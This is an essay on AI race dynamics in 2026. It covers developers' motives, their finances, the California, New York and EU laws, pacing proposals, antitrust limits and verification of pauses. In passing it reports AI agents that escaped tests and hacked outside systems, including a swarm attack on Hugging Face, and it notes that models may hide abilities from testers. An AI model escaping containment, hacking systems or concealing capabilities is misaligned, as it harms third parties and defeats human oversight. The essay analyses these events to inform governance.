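One of METR's investigators drew the opposite lesson from the one NASA drew. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI did slow down after learning that its systems were less safe than it had believed, and Tan's model also predicts a longer wait in that case. But Condon quotes President Donald Trump as saying after the September incidents that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China.

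Developers had accidents in 2026 and also showed real restraint, but these events rarely fit the argument that competition drives developers past their own limits and into catastrophe. The worst accidents happened during tests. None clearly breached a safety framework, and there was no proof that competition had caused them. The pauses ended within weeks, before any developer had to choose between keeping a limit and keeping its place among the leaders.

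## Greed, fear of rivals and other motives

The right remedy for a breached safety limit depends on the motive behind the breach. A large enough fine could stop a greedy company, but it might not stop one that expects a reckless rival to win if it holds back. Proof that the rival had stopped would reassure the fearful company, but a greedy one might see a chance to take the market the rival left open.

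Greed and fear predict different behavior, and so does a third motive, the sincere belief that one's own company is safer than the others:

| | Greed | Fear of a rival | Belief in being the safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no rivals | Crosses the line if that pays | Keeps to the line | Trusts its own judgment of the danger |
| With a secure lead | Keeps going | Slows down | Slows down if it sees a danger itself |
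| If rivals provably stop | Takes their customers | Stops too | May carry on |
| Towards regulation | Resists rules that cost it money | Wants rules that bind everyone | Asks for rules while racing |
| Likely remedy | Liability and fines | Agreements with inspections | Outside assessment of its safety |

None of these signs is conclusive. A greedy company may also ask for regulation if the rules would hurt its competitors more. Both greed and fear can make a developer rush when rivals are close, because a delay then loses more sales and makes it more likely that somebody else wins. A developer's behavior when it was well ahead is better evidence of its motive.

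### Developers in the lead

Every frontier developer has had rivals, so nobody knows how a monopolist would behave, but three decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic come fairly close to a test. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when no competitor had released anything comparable. By its own account, it spent six months making the model safer before releasing it in March 2023. Two years later, when several rivals were close behind OpenAI, its testers told the Financial Times that they had days for work that had once taken months.

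Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and says it held the model back partly to avoid starting a race. It released Claude the following March, after ChatGPT had started one. In 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, Anthropic again held off on general sales for a while.

A company that cared only about money would probably have sold these models sooner, so the cases are evidence against greed as the sole motive. They fit fear of rivals better, since both companies took extra time when they had it. But the explanations for the delays come from the companies themselves, and GPT-4 may have needed some of those months to become a good product. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT, based on a weaker model, while GPT-4 was still unreleased. The delays lasted only months, so they don't show that a leading company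 would give up years of profit.

### The money at stake

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to spend more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. The companies need to sell a great deal of AI to recover these costs, so each new commitment makes a long pause more expensive.

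Anthropic also has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate it would take about six years to earn $417 billion and twelve to earn $800 billion, so its plans depend on rapid growth. A developer in this position has a reason to hurry even without a rival, much as the threat of bankruptcy pushes the organisations in Rasmussen's model towards the limit of safe operation.

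A short pause, however, would not ruin Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand in October and had spent very little of what it had raised. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time, at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Anthropic, 2026). The offering and a simultaneous private sale brought in $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Together, these sums are more than three times the company's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate, so lack of cash would be a poor excuse for ending a pause after a few weeks.

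OpenAI is still private. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the company's latest funding round, and *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) calls it a bridge to a public offering. OpenAI told investors in February that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, according to *OpenAI即将完成300亿美元融资，估值1.25万亿美元* (杨, 2026).

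Employees also have a personal stake. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held $232 billion in shares at the offering price, an average of about $44 million each. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Until that report, an employee with average holdings who had sold the first 10% would lose about $4 million on paper if the share price fell by 10%.

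These shareholders include the people who test models and judge whether they have reached a capability threshold. Karnofsky thought that the cost of a pause to the company had already put pressure on such judgments, and owning shares gives employees a personal financial reason to conclude that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models at the end of November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, which is hard to explain if its decisions depend only on employees' wealth.

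### What the founders plan to give away

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values the promise at $112 billion. Each founder would keep about $4 billion.

A founder who keeps the promise can hardly be racing mainly for personal luxury, but may still want as large a fortune as possible to spend on good causes. In Tan's model, giving half the winnings to charity made a player somewhat less eager to deploy first, because the player placed no value on the charity's work. A player who valued a donated dollar as much as a kept one would be just as eager as before. The founders can also change their minds. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, points out that the company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable.

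Founders can give away most of their wealth and still keep power over their company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders, acting together through a company they own, have 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Sataua calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help direct those votes. This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to hurry, but it also suits anyone who wants to control a powerful technology. The ownership rules can't show which purpose matters more to the founders.

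### Corporate structures meant to restrain greed

OpenAI once had a direct safeguard against greed. It began as a non-profit, and when it created a commercial arm in 2019, it capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI made extraordinary profits, and investors would be most tempted to accept a risk to everyone else when profits that large were possible.

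In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped arrangement with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint its board. The foundation now gains when the company's value rises, which could make it less willing to stop a profitable project. However, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The rule is strong as written, but an outsider would struggle to prove what a director had considered.

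It is hard to tell whether greed or fear of rivals drove the change. Removing the cap increased investors' possible gains, but OpenAI also argued that it needed a normal structure to raise the money its competitors could raise. SoftBank, one of its largest investors, had made part of its investment conditional on the restructuring.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company, will choose a majority of the board. Mowshowitz argues that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. If so,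 the people best placed to overrule the trust also have large shareholdings.

### What executives tell different audiences

Leaders of AI companies often say that they would slow down if others did. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, former US Treasury official Connor Martin says the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma because none wants to slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage. But if that assurance would be enough for them to slow down, they are in a coordination game instead.

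Martin also describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually invent whatever can be invented. Whether or not it is correct, this belief makes one's own restraint seem useless, as does assuming in Tan's model that a rival will deploy in any case. It also relieves people of responsibility for going ahead.

Blaming rivals is convenient for executives, so what they say about their motives is better evidence if it went against their interests or if they didn't expect the public to hear it. In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which became public only through Musk's later lawsuit, suggests that concern about a rival was there from the start and isn't just a recent excuse.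 But it was also partly a pitch to Musk, who was known to worry about Google, so Altman had a reason to raise that concern even in private.

Altman's explanation for delaying OpenAI's public offering shows how hard it is to check a stated motive. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying in September that "given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment". But The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027, and a major consideration was the fall in SpaceX's shares after its own offering. In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that the company would go public in 2027, 杨 reports. Safety may have strengthened the case for waiting, but the company seems to have had the later date in mind before Altman gave safety as the reason.

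Anthropic's filing for its public offering is more reliable than an interview in one respect, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. But companies also fill such filings with warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic says there that it won't slow frontier AI development alone, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), the development that worries its critics most. This supports the claim that competition matters, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic fears losing money or fears what a less careful winner would do.

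Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the filing also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that Dario Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Money alone is a poor explanation for why someone who believes this would build AI, because a fortune is worthless to its owner after extinction. His choice makes more sense if he thinks that most of the risk will exist whether or not Anthropic takes part, or that Anthropic can reduce it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that firms can also race when the expected value of racing is negative, because losing would be worse.

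### Staff who resigned

Some employees have left AI companies because they thought the companies were taking safety too lightly. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint describes greed more than fear, though a company may also rush out a product because a rival is about to launch one. Sceptics have some reason to discount his criticism, because he then joined Anthropic, a competitor.

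Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI the same year, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence of why the company's leaders acted as they did, since a sincere employee can be wrong about their motives.

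Ma reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of acting irresponsibly. This was probably Jacob Coxon. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Coxon as a former Anthropic researcher who warned that week that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the warning. Hubinger's agreement makes the concern harder to dismiss as a former employee's grievance, but it also shows that people who share a fear can disagree about whether to leave. Those who stay may be more likely to believe that their company is making things safer, so departures alone could make its workforce more confident of this.

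### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

The dismissals at OpenAI in autumn 2026 are harder to judge because the two sides give different reasons for them. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). A week later the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

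*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

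OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell whether sharing it broke a reasonable rule. Both accounts could also be partly true, because a company can enforce a real rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing or commercially valuable. Whatever OpenAI's motive, dismissals like these could make a race harder to slow. Rivals need to learn about each other's precautions before they can trust each other, and employees will share less if they think they could be fired for it.

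### What researchers and the public want

The best survey question for separating fear of rivals from other motives asks about a change in speed that would give no rival an advantage. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some of them what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower speed, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Many researchers therefore wanted faster progress for reasons other than fear of rivals, and an agreement that removed that fear would not have persuaded them to slow down. The answers predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

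Company employees may see the danger differently from other experts. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,013 experts, in which 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The gap could come from employees' financial interests, from what they know about their companies' precautions, or from sceptics choosing to work elsewhere. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter in July 2026 supporting ways to pace development, but the signatories are not a representative sample.

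Most Americans prefer caution to speed in AI development. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked 3,128 adults in 2025 to choose between the two. *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) reports that 80% chose to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9% chose to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. The Special Competitive Studies Project promotes American technological leadership, so it had little reason to want this result. But the question didn't mention a rival country that might go faster, and some respondents may have cared more about data security than about catastrophe.

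In a survey of 2,000 American adults the same year, the Future of Life Institute found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who would wait for proof with people who oppose development altogether, so it doesn't show how many would accept a temporary limit.

### Whether safety pays

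Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful, and lawsuits have apparently changed how some of them behave. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. Character.AI, which also faced lawsuits over harm to young users, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s that November. Public anger and pressure from regulators probably contributed to both changes. The lawsuits concerned harm to identifiable users of a particular product, so the companies' responses are weak evidence of how companies treat catastrophic risks.

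Nolan reports that Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon brought new users to its app, but that the company's filing warns the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Customers also respond quickly to how well a model works. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's 45% growth in the third quarter disappointing, and partly blames users' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI had paused some work on Astra in August for safety reasons, but the delay of a few weeks evidently didn't stop the model from competing.

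Insurers could require precautions before covering a developer, but only for losses they can afford to pay. Anthropic warns in its filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A developer without insurance has more of its own money at risk, which may make it more careful, at least about moderate accidents.

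Investors seem to restrain developers even less. In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, The New York Times reported that a public offering could value OpenAI at $1 trillion. After the attack and two pauses, investors still valued the company at $1.25 trillion. Dina reports that this was below OpenAI's earlier target, so the incidents may have had some effect, but they clearly didn't scare investors away.

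Anthropic's investors bought shares despite an explicit warning about existential risk, though they may have believed it. An investor who thinks AI might kill everyone faces that danger with or without the shares, so it does not affect the decision to buy, just as the harm from a disaster does not affect Tan's comparison. Investors are likely to punish a developer for losing customers or incurring a large fine, but they have little financial reason to punish it for risking human extinction.

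## Attempts to bind all developers at once

Investors are unlikely to stop a developer from taking a catastrophic risk, and few developers want to stop alone, so the obvious remedy is a rule that binds them all. By December 2026, California and the European Union had laws on frontier AI in force, New York's was about to take effect, and the heads of the leading American developers had publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. Most of these measures require companies to disclose more, but very few specify when they must stop.

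### Laws that leave the line to the company

California's Senate Bill 53 places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and take in more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that includes their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, and report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

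A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore fine a developer that breaks a promise to pause, but not one that openly deletes the promise first. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

New York came closer to setting a limit on what developers could release. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and made the rest similar to California's law. From January 2027, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a repeated violation can cost them $3 million.

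The European Union's AI Act is stronger. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Under a code of practice that most leading Western developers have signed at least in part, each company defines the level of risk it considers acceptable and promises not to go ahead if the risk is higher. But the European Commission can now overrule the company. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of revenue.

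The Commission hasn't yet shown how it will use these powers. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, over agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the act doesn't apply to the kind of testing in which the worst accidents of 2026 happened.

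### Washington's informal controls

The United States has no comparable federal law. An executive order of June 2026 created a "voluntary framework" for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. It cited undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

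*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. If so, the system has no published standard. Officials can stop a model, but developers can't know in advance what would lead them to do so, and the public can't tell whether they acted for safety reasons.

In September President Trump chose self-regulation over a new law. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control that each company should have: monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding",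 creates no legal duties and sets no level of danger at which anyone must stop.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on the same day, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the safety staff might have acted on those warnings, but under the accord it would also be free to ignore them.

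| Measure | Who draws the safety line | Can the company loosen it? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company | Yes, if it publishes the change and a reason | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company | Yes, on similar terms | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | The company, subject to the Commission's judgment | Yes, but the Commission can demand more | Up to 3% of turnover, or limits on sale |
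| US access before release | Officials, case by case | The line isn't public | Export controls and informal requests |
| White House Accord | The company | Yes | None in law |

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates the ability to evaluate risk from "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. California's law mostly improves risk evaluation. Europe's law offers some capability restraint, at least for models on sale, and so do Washington's informal controls, though no published rule ties those controls to safety.

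### From an open letter to a speed limit

Developers have tried to arrange restraint among themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

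The employees' letter of July, *Pacing the Frontier*, was more modest. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories within days, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI supported the letter, but put the need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

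Seven weeks later Anthropic's chief executive moved that point to the present. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI was increasingly building its own successors, and a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
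2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The other two depend on other people.

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Hassabis added that the details still needed work, and Altman promised to bring in evaluators too. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman also thought OpenAI could address safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. None of the three named a speed or a date. In mid-November, Leicht was still complaining in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what pacing meant or how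 to enforce it.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a government power to block risky training. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

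A fixed wait after each model slows development proportionally more as AI shortens the time needed to build one. A developer that needs 90 days to build each model, and relies on each to build the next, can make about four a year. A 14-day wait after each one reduces that to three and a half, and a 90-day wait reduces it to two. If AI cut the building time to 10 days, the developer could make 36 models a year with no wait and 15 with a 14-day wait, but fewer than four with a 90-day wait. Real research would slow less, because staff could keep working with the older model during the wait.

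Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day version for itself, along with a delay of at least six weeks in the main training of its next model, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It made these real but small sacrifices before any rival had matched them, which counts against the view that companies only ever offer to slow down together. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news, whereas AI stocks had fallen in the week of the September essay, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently didn't expect the company to lose its competitive position by waiting two weeks.

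### A standards body, and who could make it bite

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to an essay that Hassabis published in July. Hassabis would base the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Musk would instead have rivals test each other's models, including those of three or four leading Chinese companies. Competitors have the skill and motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them.

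The financial authority can fine or expel its members, and these penalties matter because American law requires most stockbrokers to belong and a federal agency supervises the authority. By contrast, a developer could leave a voluntary AI body after failing a test. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the faults the testers find.

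### Why companies may not be allowed to agree

American competition law is a further obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to stop developing products looks much like a cartel. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. But they treat some agreements as illegal whatever the justification, and a deal to limit output is a standard example.

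The risk depends on the design. Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still halts another's product.
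- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, a court could condemn it without considering safety at all.

Features such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but they would also prove an illegal agreement. Defending the pause on safety grounds might not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that competitive bidding endangered the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company's lawyers may not want to spend years testing this in court when the company could owe triple damages.

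Antitrust law is a weaker excuse for doing nothing. It doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone, letting evaluators in or publishing its safety methods. It also generally allows competitors to lobby together for a law that would bind them all. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution, because obeying a statute isn't a conspiracy.

Congress may now be more willing to pass a law that binds all developers. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require evaluators inside frontier developers, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may be unreceptive, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's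 plan has also been received coolly almost everywhere outside Anthropic.

### What governments have promised each other

An American law would still leave out China. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer or user may cross, with strong enforcement. The signatories gave examples, such as a ban on AI that copies itself without control, but left governments to choose the limits. By December 2026, governments had announced no such agreement.

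The United States and China have talked about AI but put little in writing. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, according to Axios (September 2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A White House fact sheet records the steps towards the channel. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side may build.

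Most of what the two presidents reportedly agreed to in Shenzhen in November is vaguer. Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026) found no written statement released after the talks that included this. Two years earlier, the White House had at least put in writing that Presidents Biden and Xi wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

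According to ABC News, Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. Amodei compares the speed limit to treaties that capped the number of missiles, but inspectors could check those caps by counting missiles.

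### What outsiders can check

The difficulty of checking depends on what a developer has promised:

| Promise | How outsiders could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Build no more large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales | What the chips are computing |
| Keep training runs below a set size | Records kept by the chips | Unregistered chips and more efficient methods |
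| Wait before using a new model for research | Evaluators inside the company who can read its logs | Companies that admit no evaluators |
| Stay below a capability threshold | Outside tests of the model | Abilities that the model hides or the testers fail to find |

Training runs are harder to check than buildings. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of how it trained the model, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check that the records were accurate.

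Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, the chance that none of them was used for the run is 0.99^300, or about 5%. But this works only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips and nobody has tampered with the records. No two governments have set up such a system.

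Evaluators inside companies are the most practical check available now. Under Amodei's proposal, they would have offices, badges and company laptops, much like the supervisors regulators place in some banks. They could see whether a company had cut its tests short, ignored its staff or started using a new model before the wait was over. Anthropic's published risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

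Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The evaluators' position is still weak, since a company that invited them can also ask them to leave, and the FAA's experience with Boeing shows how closeness to a company can weaken oversight. Beijing would also believe little of what an evaluator in San Francisco reported. Verification is therefore furthest along among American developers, who could all admit the same evaluators, and least developed between the United States and China, whose rivalry developers cite as a reason to hurry.

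### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes academic sceptics who also read Anthropic's warnings as business strategy.

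Some of Anthropic's lobbying supports the charge. In October Politico published a bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that the bill would have overridden some state laws and would not have required evaluators to be licensed. Anthropic said the wording about state laws wasn't precise enough and promised to rewrite it. Parekh reports that by December Amodei wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed. Anthropic also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. A crackdown could keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

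The charge of capture fits the speed limit less well, because a rule that slows the most capable models holds back the leaders most and gives smaller companies time to catch up. California's law exempts companies below its revenue limit. Anthropic also partly met Sacks's challenge when it delayed its own training. Capture is better judged by what each rule does. Companies can easily use an expensive licence or a ban on distillation against competitors, but would struggle to do the same with a duty to wait before using their own models.

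### Losing ground to China

Sacks and others in Silicon Valley also argue that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them. In a hypothetical case where American developers are eight months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese developers keep theirs, the lead would last 16 months.

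Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that Chinese developers would slow down too, because the American models they could learn from and the research they could steal would be less advanced. If that cut their speed by a quarter, the same lead would last 32 months. The size of the effect is a guess, and the effect shrinks as Chinese developers rely more on their own ideas. But the argument does show that how long the lead lasts depends partly on how much American caution slows Chinese developers.

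Amodei would also limit exports of advanced chips to protect the lead. This is in tension with the third step of the plan, since China has less reason to accept a speed limit from a country that is trying to hold it back. But a government that expects to stay behind may prefer a slower race to one it will lose.

### Who holds the brake

Any rule strong enough to stop every developer gives somebody the power to decide who may continue. The American government used export controls against Anthropic without explaining the danger, in the same year it punished the company for refusing to drop its limits on military use. Officials with formal power to block training could favour obedient companies, or slow private developers while the state built its own system. A standards body run by the largest developers would raise a similar worry about private power.

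Safeguards can reduce this risk, though they slow the government's response. Under Anthropic's leaked bill, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weak, and a judge may well rule too late if the danger develops quickly. But the requirement would also make it harder for a president to punish a company for its politics. Published thresholds would also help, because officials who applied them unevenly would be easier to catch.

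A uniform rule leaves officials less discretion. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. If the law applied to the government as well as companies, it would keep both from controlling such AI. But it would also give up the benefits that Amodei hopes for, and without a way to check that other countries complied, it could give the same power to any government that ignored it. Letting the race continue wouldn't prevent concentrated power either, because by the developers' own assumptions, the winner would have more power than any regulator.
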